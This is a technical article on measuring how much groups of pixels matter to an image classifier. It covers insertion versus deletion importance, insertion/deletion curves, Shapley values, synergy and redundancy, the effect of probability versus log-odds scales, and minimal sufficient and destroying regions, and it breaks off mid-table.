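# Measuring the importance of a group of pixels by removal and by insertion

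## Two ways to measure what a group of pixels contributes

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. It is nearly always a neural network, and in most systems the scores are probabilities that sum to 1. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives three examples from VGG-16, a network with 1,000 classes. A photograph of a dog with a book got 35% for "greyhound", a bowl of ramen got 50% for "soup bowl", and an octopus on the ocean floor got 70% for "eel". The last answer is wrong, and the score doesn't show which part of the picture led to it.

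A classifier's correct answers can also hide a problem. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, imagine a dataset in which polar bears are the only class that appears with snow. A classifier could then get every polar bear right by detecting snow and ignoring the animal. Two experiments on a single photograph would help show whether it does this. The first deletes only the snow and records how far the "polar bear" score falls. The second starts from an empty picture, adds only the snow, and records how far the score rises. The two experiments often give different answers, even though both seem to measure how much the classifier relies on snow.

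### Saliency maps, and why pixels come in groups

Researchers usually show which parts of an image a classifier relies on with a saliency map, which gives each pixel or patch one importance number and is typically drawn as a heat map over the photograph. There are many ways to compute these numbers. Some use gradients, which describe how the score would respond to a tiny change in a pixel's colour. Others change the picture substantially and run the classifier again. The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* starts with the simplest of these, "leave-one-out", which divides the image into subregions, sets the pixels of one subregion to zero, measures how much the prediction changes, and then repeats this for the other subregions.

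One reason to mask subregions rather than single pixels is that single pixels can be masked in too many ways to try them all. A common input size is 224 × 224, or 50,176 pixels, and each pixel can be present or absent, which gives 2 to the power 50,176 possible masks. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) also warn in *RISE* that masking pixels independently may have adversarial effects, meaning that slight changes in pixel values change the score a lot. Their own masks begin as a coarse 7 × 7 grid, which they then enlarge with soft edges.

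The most important reason here is that neighbouring pixels carry overlapping information. Blacking out one pixel of the bear's fur hardly changes the score, because the pixels around it still carry the same information. Repeating this for every pixel in turn may therefore produce a map that is close to zero all over the animal, even when the classifier depends heavily on it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing* that this applies to features in general, since removing correlated features one at a time can give each of them almost no importance even if they matter a lot collectively.

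In practice, the unit is a patch (a square from a regular grid) or a segment (an irregular region that follows colours and edges, also called a superpixel). *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) gives all its definitions for pixels and then computes with patches. The definitions below work for any group of pixels, including an object outlined by hand.

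### The masked-image score and the two importances

Let N be the set of all pixels in the picture, S any group of them, and N∖S the remaining pixels. The masked-image score v(S) is the classifier's score for the class when the picture keeps the pixels in S and a replacement, such as black, grey or a blur, fills the rest. The choice of replacement can change the answer, so assume for now that it is fixed. v(N) is the score of the original picture, and v(∅) is the score of a picture that consists entirely of replacement. v(∅) need not be zero, since a classifier also returns scores for a plain grey rectangle.

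Game theorists call a function like v, which assigns a number to every subset, a cooperative game. The pixels are the players, and the score is what a team of them earns. Covert and colleagues show that 26 existing explanation methods are all based on such a function. The methods differ in how they remove features, which output they track, and how they summarize the function for a person to read. The output can be a probability, but Sumiyasu and colleagues describe the log-odds, log(P/(1−P)), as the typical choice for image classifiers, where P is the probability of the class. The worked numbers below use probabilities because they are easier to check by hand.

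The insertion importance of a group S is the gain from showing the group alone:

$$v(S) - v(\varnothing)$$

Its deletion importance is the loss from removing the group from the full image:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$$

Insertion importance measures what a group of pixels does alone, and deletion importance measures what is lost without it. Computing both for one group takes four runs of the classifier, but the results of two of them, v(∅) and v(N), can be reused for every other group in the same picture.

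Suppose the polar bear photograph has just two patches, one with the bear and one with the snow, and that the classifier gives these (invented) scores for "polar bear":

| What the picture keeps | Masked-image score | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | v(∅) | 0.10 |
| the snow | v({snow}) | 0.20 |
| the bear | v({bear}) | 0.60 |
| bear and snow | v(N) | 0.90 |

The bear's insertion importance is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. Removing the bear leaves the snow, so the bear's deletion importance is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. For the snow, insertion importance is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 and deletion importance is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

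This classifier's reliance on the snow is 0.10 when measured by inserting the snow, and three times as much when measured by deleting it. Both results are correct, but they compare different pairs of pictures. Insertion compares a blank picture with one showing only the snow, while deletion compares the picture of the bear and snow with one showing only the bear.

The two measurements can agree. Suppose the classifier that Dabkowski and Gal worry about, which responds only to snow, scores 0.90 when there is snow and 0.10 otherwise. The snow's insertion and deletion importance are both 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and the bear's are both zero, so either experiment would show that the classifier relies on the snow rather than the bear.

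Deletion is more common than insertion. Covert and colleagues catalogue several methods that score a feature by removing it from the complete input, including occlusion, which slides a blank square across the picture. They list only one method, "univariate predictors", that scores a feature by adding it to an empty input, and it is mainly used to choose variables for a model, not to explain pictures. So an importance score computed by changing one region at a time is more likely to be a deletion score, even if it isn't labeled as one.

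### Insertion and deletion curves

The words "insertion" and "deletion" have another, closely related meaning in this literature, which comes from Petsiuk and colleagues. Their method for making saliency maps, RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), runs the classifier on several thousand randomly masked copies of the picture and gives each pixel a number based on the average score of the copies that kept it. They also needed a way to tell good maps from bad ones. A common test checked whether a map highlighted the object inside a box drawn by a person. They thought this was unfair, because if a classifier recognises a car partly by the road, a map that highlights the road is correct but does worse on the test.

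Their alternative takes the map's own ranking of the pixels and tries it out on the classifier. For the deletion curve:

1. Run the classifier on the full picture and write down the score.
2. Set the next batch of pixels, in the map's order of importance, to zero and write down the new score.
3. Carry on until no original pixels are left.
4. Plot score against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

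A good map ranks the most important pixels first, so the score drops quickly as pixels are removed and the area under the curve is small. The insertion curve tracks the score as the original pixels are restored, in the same order, to a heavily blurred copy of the image, so a large area is good.

The polar bear picture gives a curve with only two steps. If each patch fills half of the picture and a map ranks the bear first, the deletion curve goes from 0.90 to 0.20 to 0.10. Its average height is 0.55 over the first half and 0.15 over the second, so its area is 0.35. The insertion curve goes from 0.10 to 0.60 to 0.90, with an area of 0.55. A map that ranks the snow first gets 0.55 for deletion and 0.35 for insertion, so it is worse on both measures.

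The same two areas appear again with their roles swapped because insertion and deletion are closely related. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that inserting the k most important pixels produces the same picture as removing all the others. An insertion curve is therefore a deletion curve for the reversed ranking, read backwards, provided that both use the same replacement for removed pixels.

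RISE uses a different replacement for each direction. Petsiuk and colleagues insert pixels into a blurred image, because a classifier might mistake an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon. They delete pixels by setting them to a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Each choice is sensible for its purpose, but the two published curves therefore belong to two different functions v, and comparing the areas under them mixes the effect of direction with the effect of replacement.

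These are their results for ResNet50, another standard network, on the ImageNet validation images:

| Map-making method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME, which fits an additive model to masked copies | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM, which uses gradients and internal features | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window (occlusion) | 0.142 | 0.662 |

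The four methods rank in the same order in both columns, and also in the results for VGG16. But these results grade maps, whereas insertion and deletion importance measure a group of pixels. After k pixels, the drop in the deletion curve is the deletion importance of the map's top k pixels, and the rise in the insertion curve is their insertion importance, provided both use the same replacement. The curves therefore give the importances only of groups that the map's ranking passes through. With 49 patches, that is 49 groups out of 2 to the power 49, and "all the snow" will usually not be one of them. The area then averages over all the steps, and the table averages over thousands of pictures, so two maps can keep the same order in both columns even when particular groups have very different insertion and deletion importances.

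Even when the curves are used to grade maps, they reward different qualities. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion favours maps that pick out important regions sharply, while insertion favours more spread-out maps, which include relevant secondary information. The paper recommends trusting deletion more, arguing that its test pictures stay close to the original, while insertion starts far from it, in this case with a black image. That argument is reasonable for the early steps, where most of the change in score happens, but by the end of a deletion curve the picture is as empty as at the start of an insertion curve.

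### The Shapley value

Insertion importance looks at a group when nothing else is present, and deletion importance looks at it when everything else is. In between lie all the pictures in which some of the rest is present. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, takes all of them into account. It is a pixel's gain in score averaged over all orders in which the pixels could be added. For a pixel or patch i out of n,

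$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

The term in square brackets is the gain when i joins a group S already in place. The binomial coefficient counts the groups of that size, so dividing by it gives the average gain for each size, from 0 up to n − 1. The factor 1/n then averages over the sizes.

With two patches there are only two orders. The bear adds 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 if it goes in first and 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 if it goes in after the snow, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.60. For the snow the gains are 0.10 and 0.30, with an average of 0.20. The two values sum to 0.80, which is v(N) − v(∅). This holds for any number of patches and is known as efficiency. Covert and colleagues regard efficiency as a main reason to prefer the Shapley value, since it means the values divide the total score among the patches.

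With two patches, the Shapley value is halfway between insertion and deletion importance, because S can only be empty or contain the other patch. This doesn't hold in general for more patches. With n patches, a patch's insertion and deletion importance each get a weight of 1/n. On a 7 × 7 grid, that is 2/49 for both together, or about 4%. The other 96% of the weight goes to partly filled pictures, so the Shapley value need not lie between the two importances.

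### Two separate tasks from the start

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, describe a "deletion game" and a "preservation game" for finding the important region of a picture. Each is a search for a mask, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each pixel to keep. The deletion game looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the score drop sharply. The preservation game looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is removed. For a given picture, v(N) and v(∅) are fixed, so the deletion game looks for a small group with high deletion importance and the preservation game for a small group with high insertion importance. Dabkowski and Gal made the same distinction that year, between a smallest "destroying" region and a smallest "sufficient" one. In 2019, *Interpretable and Fine-Grained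 Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* listed "explanation by preservation" and "explanation by deletion" as two definitions.

In the *Supplementary Materials* for their paper, Fong and Vedaldi also compared masks from the two games side by side and judged the deletion masks better. Their explanation is that there is always some evidence for the class to delete, whereas in a difficult picture that starts with a low score, it may be hard to amplify the evidence without introducing artefacts. They judged a page of examples by eye, and their conclusion is about which search works better, not which kind of importance is right. The comparison also doesn't show how far the two importances differ for any particular group, because each game may select a different region. To measure that difference, one has to hold the group fixed and compare v(S) − v(∅) with v(N) − v(N∖S).

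## Why removal and insertion disagree

The insertion–deletion gap of a group S is its deletion importance minus its insertion importance. Written out in masked-image scores, it is

$$\big[v(N) - v(N \setminus S)\big] - \big[v(S) - v(\varnothing)\big] = v(N) - v(N \setminus S) - v(S) + v(\varnothing)$$

For the snow in the polar bear picture, this gives 0.90 − 0.60 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.20, which is the snow's deletion importance of 0.30 minus its insertion importance of 0.10.

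Game theorists call the right-hand side the interaction between two players, here the group S and the rest of the image. Sumiyasu and colleagues use the same four terms to measure how much one set of patches adds to another. The bear alone raises the score by 0.50 and the snow alone by 0.10, for a sum of 0.60. Together they raise it by 0.80, so the gap is 0.20. A positive gap means synergy, where the group and the rest together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. A negative gap means redundancy, because they supply overlapping evidence. If the gap is zero, insertion and deletion agree.

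Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) point out in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that an interaction has no effect on the score until all its members are present. Insertion adds a group first, when it has nothing to interact with, while deletion treats the group as the last one added and so counts the whole interaction. Deletion therefore counts the 0.20 interaction between the bear and the snow twice, once for each, and their deletion importances add up to 1.00 even though the whole picture is worth only 0.80.

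### When either patch is enough, and when both are needed

The disagreement is largest in two extreme cases. Suppose a picture has two patches and the score is always 0 or 1:

| Case | Nothing shown | One patch shown | Both shown | Insertion importance of each | Deletion importance of each | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either patch is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both patches are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

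In the first case, someone who only deletes patches would conclude that neither matters, because the remaining patch always keeps the score at 1. In the second, someone who only inserts them would conclude the same. (The Shapley value of each patch is 0.5 in both cases.)

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, built the first case in an image classifier. They started with an image of random noise and adjusted the pixels in two patches without changing the network. The adjustment pushed each patch towards producing a chosen score for the class, and a penalty discouraged any change in that score when only one patch was removed. They note that a removal-based definition of importance gives both patches zero, although giving them equal credit might be more desirable. Because the patches are artificial, the experiment doesn't show how often photographs behave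 this way.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) gives a smaller example, a network whose output saturates. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output. The gradient is also zero there, so a gradient-based saliency map would give both inputs zero importance, just as deleting them one at a time does.

Most redundancy is partial. Sumiyasu and colleagues use a task in which the score is the sum of the distinct numbers in a collection, so 2, 2 and 1 score 3. Each 2 has an insertion importance of 2 and a deletion importance of 0, so its gap is −2. The 1 has an importance of 1 by both measures. If we treat the two 2s as one group, the group has an importance of 2 by both measures, and its gap is zero. The gap measures only the interaction between a group and the rest of the image, so it depends on which pixels we group together.

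### The object and its context have the same gap

Swapping S and N∖S in the identity only swaps the two middle terms, so a group always has the same gap as everything outside it. In the polar bear picture, the bear and the snow both have a gap of 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. This is true for any classifier and any picture, as long as "context" means every pixel outside the object and all four scores use the same replacement.

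The claim that context is more important when removed than when inserted applies equally to the object if the claim is about the difference between the two importances. Averaging over thousands of photographs doesn't change this, because the difference is the same for the context and the object in every photograph.

The ratio can differ. Deletion importance divided by insertion importance is

$$1 + \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{insertion importance}}$$

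which is 3 for the snow and 1.4 for the bear. But the gap is the same for both, so when it is positive (and both insertion importances are too), the larger ratio always belongs to whichever part does less on its own. A large ratio for context thus combines two facts: there is synergy, and the context alone raises the score less than the object alone. Few people would find the second fact surprising.

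The ratio is also unstable when insertion importance is close to zero. With the same gap of 0.20, the ratio is 21 if the context alone raises the score by 0.01, and −19 if it lowers the score by 0.01. An average of such ratios could depend mostly on a few pictures in which the context alone barely changes the score.

### The gap depends on the scale of the score

So far the score has been a probability. Now suppose the classifier adds up evidence in log-odds (the logit scale), where 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. A blank picture has log-odds of −4, the object adds 4 and the context adds 2. The last two columns show a second classifier, for which the object adds 8 instead of 4.

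| What the picture keeps | Log-odds, object +4 | Probability | Log-odds, object +8 | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | −4 | 0.018 | −4 | 0.018 |
| the context | −2 | 0.119 | −2 | 0.119 |
| the object | 0 | 0.500 | 4 | 0.982 |
| object and context | 2 | 0.881 | 6 | 0.998 |

For both classifiers, inserting the context raises the log-odds by 2 and removing it lowers them by 2, so the gap is zero. In the first classifier, inserting the context raises the probability by 0.10, while removing it lowers the probability by 0.38. The corresponding changes for the object are 0.48 and 0.76, so the gap is 0.28 for both the context and the object. In the second classifier, inserting the context also raises the probability by 0.10, but removing it lowers the probability by just 0.02. The context therefore looks synergistic in the first classifier and redundant in the second, although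 it supplies the same evidence in both.

Removal and insertion disagree because probability is an S-shaped function of log-odds, steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Its slope at probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.018 at p = 0.018 or p = 0.982. Inserting the context raises the log-odds from −4 to −2, where the curve is fairly flat. Removing it from the first classifier's full picture lowers them from 2 to 0, where the curve is steep. Removing it from the second classifier's full picture lowers them from 6 to 4, where the curve is even flatter than between −4 and −2.

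The gap changes sign when the object adds 6. More generally, if the evidence adds in log-odds and both parts support the class, the gap in probability is positive exactly when v(N) + v(∅) is less than 1. This sum is 0.90 and 1.02 for the two classifiers in the table. With 1,000 classes, a blank picture might score about 0.001 for the class in question. Additive evidence would then look like synergy in every picture that scores below 0.999. A positive gap in probability is therefore only weak evidence that a classifier does more than add.

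The classifier in the polar bear example shows synergy on both the probability and log-odds scales. Here v(N) + v(∅) is exactly 1, so additive evidence would have produced no gap in probability, but the gap is 0.20. In log-odds, the four scores are −2.20 for nothing, −1.39 for the snow, 0.41 for the bear and 2.20 for both, which gives a gap of 0.98.

Some methods use a third scale. Covert and colleagues list two, LossSHAP and CXPlain, that track the loss on an individual prediction. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. These are the results for the first classifier in the table, assuming its class is the correct one:

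| Score | Context inserted | Context removed | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-odds | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.38 | +0.28 |
| Logarithm of the probability | 1.9 | 0.6 | −1.3 |

So the same classifier, looking at the same picture, shows no interaction, synergy or redundancy depending on how we write down its output.

The choice between log-odds and probability can affect rankings less than it affects gaps. Logistic regression is additive in log-odds and therefore has interactions of every order in probability, but Hama and colleagues prove that sorting its features by Shapley value gives the same ranking on both scales. This doesn't hold for every model. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows a case in which the ranking of the important features changes between the two scales.

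### Which scale to use

The choice of scale depends on the question. If a decision is based on the probability itself, as with an alarm that goes off at 0.5, probability is the natural scale. Removing the first classifier's context lowers its score from 0.88 to 0.50, which matters to anyone relying on the alarm, whether or not the evidence is additive. Hama and colleagues also suggest that probability may be easier to interpret.

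Log-odds are better than probability for testing whether the classifier combines the object and context or just adds them up, because simple addition in log-odds gives a gap of zero. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) uses a model that is linear in log-odds to show that a feature's importance can be independent of the other features' values in log-odds but depend on them in probability. However, log-odds exaggerate changes in probability close to 0 and 1. Going from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3, which is more than the context adds in the example, though few decisions would depend on that change.

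Log-odds differ from the raw class scores inside the network, which are also called logits. A final step called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change a saliency map computed from the raw scores. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a network altered to add to every raw score an amount that depends on one corner of an internal layer. This badly distorts saliency maps computed from the raw scores but doesn't change those computed from the probabilities.

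Masking has the same weakness. If a network adds 5 to every class's raw score whenever a corner of the picture is visible, deleting that corner lowers every score by 5 but changes no prediction. Log-odds computed from the final probabilities don't have this problem.

Researchers haven't settled whether saliency maps in general should use probabilities or raw scores. Lerma and Lucas mostly favour probabilities, but make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose gradients can vanish when the classifier is very confident. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) reports that most methods use raw scores. It shows that switching Grad-CAM to probabilities in effect subtracts the maps of competing classes, which helps when the raw map also highlights another object. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), Grad-CAM and its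 relatives tended to do better with probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients did better with raw scores. These findings are mostly about gradients, so we can't infer much from them about masking.

It makes sense to report the gap between removal and insertion in both probability and log-odds, since the same four runs of the classifier give both. If the gap has the same sign on both scales, as it does for the polar bear, the conclusion doesn't depend on which scale is used. If the gap is zero in log-odds but positive in probability, it comes from the curve that converts log-odds to probability.

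When the replacement is random, as with noise, the result also depends on whether log-odds or probabilities are averaged. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example in which the log-odds are 0 half the time and 4 the other half. Averaging the log-odds gives 2, but averaging the probabilities gives 0.74, which converts to log-odds of only 1.05.

### The same comparison in statistics

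Statisticians face the same problem when they measure how much a variable contributes to a prediction. They can measure how well it predicts alone, or how much worse the prediction gets when it is the only variable left out. Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2025), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, call these "keep-one-in" and "leave-one-out" and use them to study which patient characteristics change the effect of a treatment. As in the two extreme cases above, keep-one-in is close to zero for a variable that predicts only through interactions with others, and leave-one-out is close to zero for a variable that is highly correlated with another one.

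*Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes redundancy from synergy by comparing how much a variable reduces the prediction error when used alone and when added last. There is redundancy if the reduction is larger when the variable is used alone, and synergy if it is larger when the variable is added last. In data on 6,497 wines, where the task was to predict a quality score, leave-one-out underestimated the importance of density, chlorides and volatile acidity, which overlap with other measurements. Testing each variable alone missed the role of residual sugar, which helps in combination with density. In a second dataset, of simulated particle collisions, velocity and momentum showed synergy in telling protons from pions, which makes physical sense because together they determine a particle's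 mass.

These studies fit a new model for each set of variables, however, while masking keeps the classifier fixed, and a particular classifier may not treat redundant information as redundant. Suppose that two patches always contain the same information and that a classifier adds 0.5 to its score for each. Each patch then has an importance of 0.5 by both insertion and deletion, so there is no gap. A model retrained without one patch could use the same information from the other, and leave-one-out importance would be zero.

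An experiment by Shamail and McWhite (2025), in *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, shows a similar contrast. They created a variable that was a noisy function of another and added variables to a model in random order, recording how much each reduced the error. Their measure, the L-score, detected the redundancy, but SHAP interaction values, a Shapley-based measure of how features combine in a model, did not. (The L-score runs from −1 for synergy to +1 for redundancy, so its sign is the opposite of the gap's.)

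Redundancy can appear in a fixed model too. In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting network on two noisy copies of the same signal. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, deleting inputs one at a time accounted for only 50% of the loss from deleting both copies together. With a correlation of 0.20, the share was 84%, although it varied a lot between runs.

This experiment used squared error as its score, so a forecaster that averages the two copies would also give 50%. If the true value is 1 and a missing copy counts as 0, removing one copy makes the forecast 0.5 and the squared error 0.25. Removing both makes the squared error 1. The errors from removing each copy separately add up to 0.5, half the error from removing both, even though the forecast is additive. A network could therefore produce this result without treating either copy as sufficient.

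### Interactions that cancel out

Hama and colleagues split a model's output into a separate term for every subset of its inputs. For a picture, the gap of S is then the sum of the terms for all subsets that contain pixels from both S and the rest of the picture. Some of these terms can be positive and others negative, so a gap of zero may mean only that they cancel.

For example, suppose a classifier recognises a dog if it sees the body, or if it sees both an ear and the snout. Showing the ear alone doesn't raise the score, and removing it from the full picture doesn't lower it, so the ear's importance is zero by both insertion and removal, and the gap between them is also zero. But if the snout is visible and the body hidden, adding the ear raises the score from 0 to 1. Morzywołek and colleagues also list this situation, in which a variable that is predictive only in combination with some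 of the others can be close to zero on both measures.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting synergy and redundancy separately. Its method keeps the model fixed and measures the gain from adding a feature to each subset of the other features. The smallest gain is the feature's unique contribution. Redundancy is the gain from the feature alone minus the smallest gain, and synergy is the largest gain minus the gain from the feature alone. The paper measures gains as reductions in loss, but the same definitions work for a class score. The snow then has a unique contribution of 0.10, no redundancy and a synergy of 0.20. The ear has a synergy of 1, which its gap of zero did not show.

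*Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns* (2025) makes a similar split for individual cases, but it compares models fitted with and without the feature, so it doesn't describe one fixed classifier.

The number of contexts doubles with every additional patch, so Aghilar and colleagues, who divided chest X-rays into 196 patches, could only sample the contexts. If a sample misses the context with the smallest gain, it overstates the unique contribution. On 880 X-rays, their maps had an average deletion area of 0.269, compared with 0.332 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). But a random map got 0.309, so beating Grad-CAM on this measure isn't very impressive. Tests on artificial data, where they knew each feature's role, are better evidence for the split itself. Their estimates had a correlation with the true values of 0.98 for unique contributions and 0.91 for synergy between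 pairs.

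## Regions that suffice and regions whose removal destroys the prediction

So far we have picked a group of pixels and measured how much it contributes. We can also fix the result and look for the smallest group that produces it. Dabkowski and Gal define two such groups. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of a picture that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification.

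Their example is a photograph of seals. The smallest sufficient region they found shows only one seal, with parts of the face and the whiskers. The classifier is over 90% confident that this region shows a seal, though they remark that even a person would find it difficult to recognise. The smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction is much larger, because it has to include the evidence for every seal. One face is enough for the prediction, so the evidence is redundant and deleting a single face has little effect.

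Both definitions need a cut-off t for "confident". A region S is sufficient when v(S) ≥ t, and a region D is destroying when v(N∖D) < t. A region is therefore destroying exactly when the rest of the picture is not sufficient.

Even with the same classifier and scores, the choice of cut-off strongly affects which regions suffice and which destroy the prediction when removed. The full polar bear picture scores 0.90, the bear alone 0.60 and the snow alone 0.20. With a cut-off of 0.5, the bear is both the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region. With a cut-off of 0.81, which is 90% of the full score, only the whole picture suffices, and removing either the bear or the snow destroys the prediction.

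A region whose removal destroys the prediction can also be smaller than one that suffices for it. In the earlier example where the classifier needed both patches, preserving the prediction takes two patches and destroying it takes one. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that its deletion masks generally contain fewer pixels than its preservation masks, because deleting the evidence for a class takes fewer pixels than maintaining it. For one picture in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), the two sizes are close. Keeping the best 15% of the area gives a higher score than the full picture, and removing the best 20% lowers the score about as far as removing everything.

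### Finding the regions by optimising a mask

Even a coarse 7 × 7 grid has too many possible masks to try them all. The usual way around this is to let each pixel be partly present. With a mask M, the edited picture is

$$E = X \odot M + A \odot (1 - M)$$

where X is the original, A is the replacement (a blurred copy, for example) and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A value of 1 keeps the original pixel, 0 replaces it, and anything in between mixes the two. Fong and Vedaldi write each of their two games as a minimisation, where f is the classifier's score for the class and the bars add up the entries of a mask:

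$$\text{deletion:}\quad \min_M\ \lambda \lVert 1 - M \rVert_1 + f(E)$$

$$\text{preservation:}\quad \min_M\ \lambda \lVert M \rVert_1 - f(E)$$

The deletion game penalises the area removed and any score that remains. The preservation game penalises the area kept and rewards the score. Because the mask M varies smoothly, the computer can calculate how a small change to each entry would affect the total, adjust the whole mask slightly in the best direction, and repeat. Dabkowski and Gal say this usually takes more than 100 repetitions per picture.

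The constant λ sets how heavily area is penalized, so it affects which region is selected. Suppose 10% of a picture scores 0.80 when shown alone and 25% of it scores 0.90. With λ = 1 (and area measured as a fraction of the picture), the preservation totals are 0.10 − 0.80 = −0.70 and 0.25 − 0.90 = −0.65, so the smaller region is selected because its total is lower. With λ = 0.5, the totals are −0.75 and −0.775, so the larger region is selected. *Extremal Perturbations* avoids this dependence on λ by fixing the area, finding the mask of that area with the highest score, and then looking for the smallest area whose best mask reaches a chosen score.

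A worse problem is that a mask can add a pattern of its own. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph that a classifier confidently labels "tabby cat", and a mask that changes it almost invisibly but completely destroys the prediction. In an example from *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022), the deletion mask should cover a maypole in the middle of the picture, but it creates artefacts in the sky instead. Both masks solve the minimisation without showing where the evidence is.

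The standard defence is to make fine patterns hard to draw. As *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) describes it, Fong and Vedaldi's method learns a mask of only 28 × 28 values and enlarges it, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring values, and averages over slightly shifted copies of the picture. Dabkowski and Gal also vary the replacement at random between a blur and a noisy plain colour. (They train a second network to produce masks in one pass, with both aims in a single objective.)

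They also propose a check that uses no mask at all. They take the tightest rectangle that contains the whole region, cut it out, enlarge it to the classifier's input size and run the classifier on it. With a as the rectangle's share of the picture and p as the class probability, the result is

$$s = \log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log(p)$$

and lower is better. A rectangle covering 20% of the picture with a probability of 0.8 gets −1.39, while the full picture with the same probability gets 0.22. The check is robust against patterns drawn by the mask, but it tests a larger region than the mask selected, since the rectangle includes everything between the selected pixels.

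### How much of a picture is enough

A search over a coarse grid can find several sufficient regions in one picture, whereas one run of mask optimisation gives only one. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divided each ImageNet picture into 49 patches and used beam search, which builds up combinations of patches step by step and keeps only the most promising. For 80% of the pictures, a VGG network could classify the picture confidently from a region covering at most 20% of its area.

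A narrow search found at least two sufficient regions with no patch in common in 13% of pictures, and a wider search found them in 18%, so the true share is probably higher. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), which counts a region as sufficient if it keeps 90% of the original confidence, found at least two in about 30% of 5,000 pictures when two regions could share one patch.

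In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) object to accepting a region because it keeps a set fraction of the original confidence. If the classifier is unsure about the full picture, a region can pass this test even though another class scores higher. They instead require the region alone to give the same top class as the full picture. Their tool, ReX, splits the picture into four parts, masks every combination of them, and records which combinations keep the class. It then splits the successful parts further. After 20 rounds, each with different random splits, it ranks the pixels and adds them to a blank picture in that order until the original class returns.

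They applied ReX to 15 networks, with three from each of five architectures, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures:

| Architecture | Average sufficient region, share of picture | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 88–89% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 87–90% |
| ResNet152 | 13.4–14.4% | 83–84% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80–84% |

These sizes are upper limits, because ReX guarantees that its region is sufficient but not that it is the smallest. They also depend on the masking value. An Inception network may need more of the picture because it handles large blank areas poorly, as Kelly and colleagues suggest, rather than because it uses more evidence in ordinary photographs.

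### Every sufficient region must overlap every destroying one

Researchers who analyse classifiers with formal logic use a similar pair of definitions. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that we can change to get a different class while keeping the others fixed. "Minimal" means that the set stops working if we drop any member, though a different set may be smaller. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes these "subset-minimal" explanations from "cardinally-minimal" ones, which have the fewest features possible.

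Suppose a photograph has four patches: the face of one seal (A), the head of another (B), the second seal's flippers (C), and water (D). The classifier answers "seal" if it sees A, or if it sees B and C together, and the only change we can make to a patch is to mask it. The minimal sufficient sets are {A} and {B, C}. To destroy the prediction we have to remove A and also break up the pair, so the minimal destroying sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. Each sufficient set shares a patch with each destroying set:

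| | Destroying set {A, B} | Destroying set {A, C} |
| --- | --- | --- |
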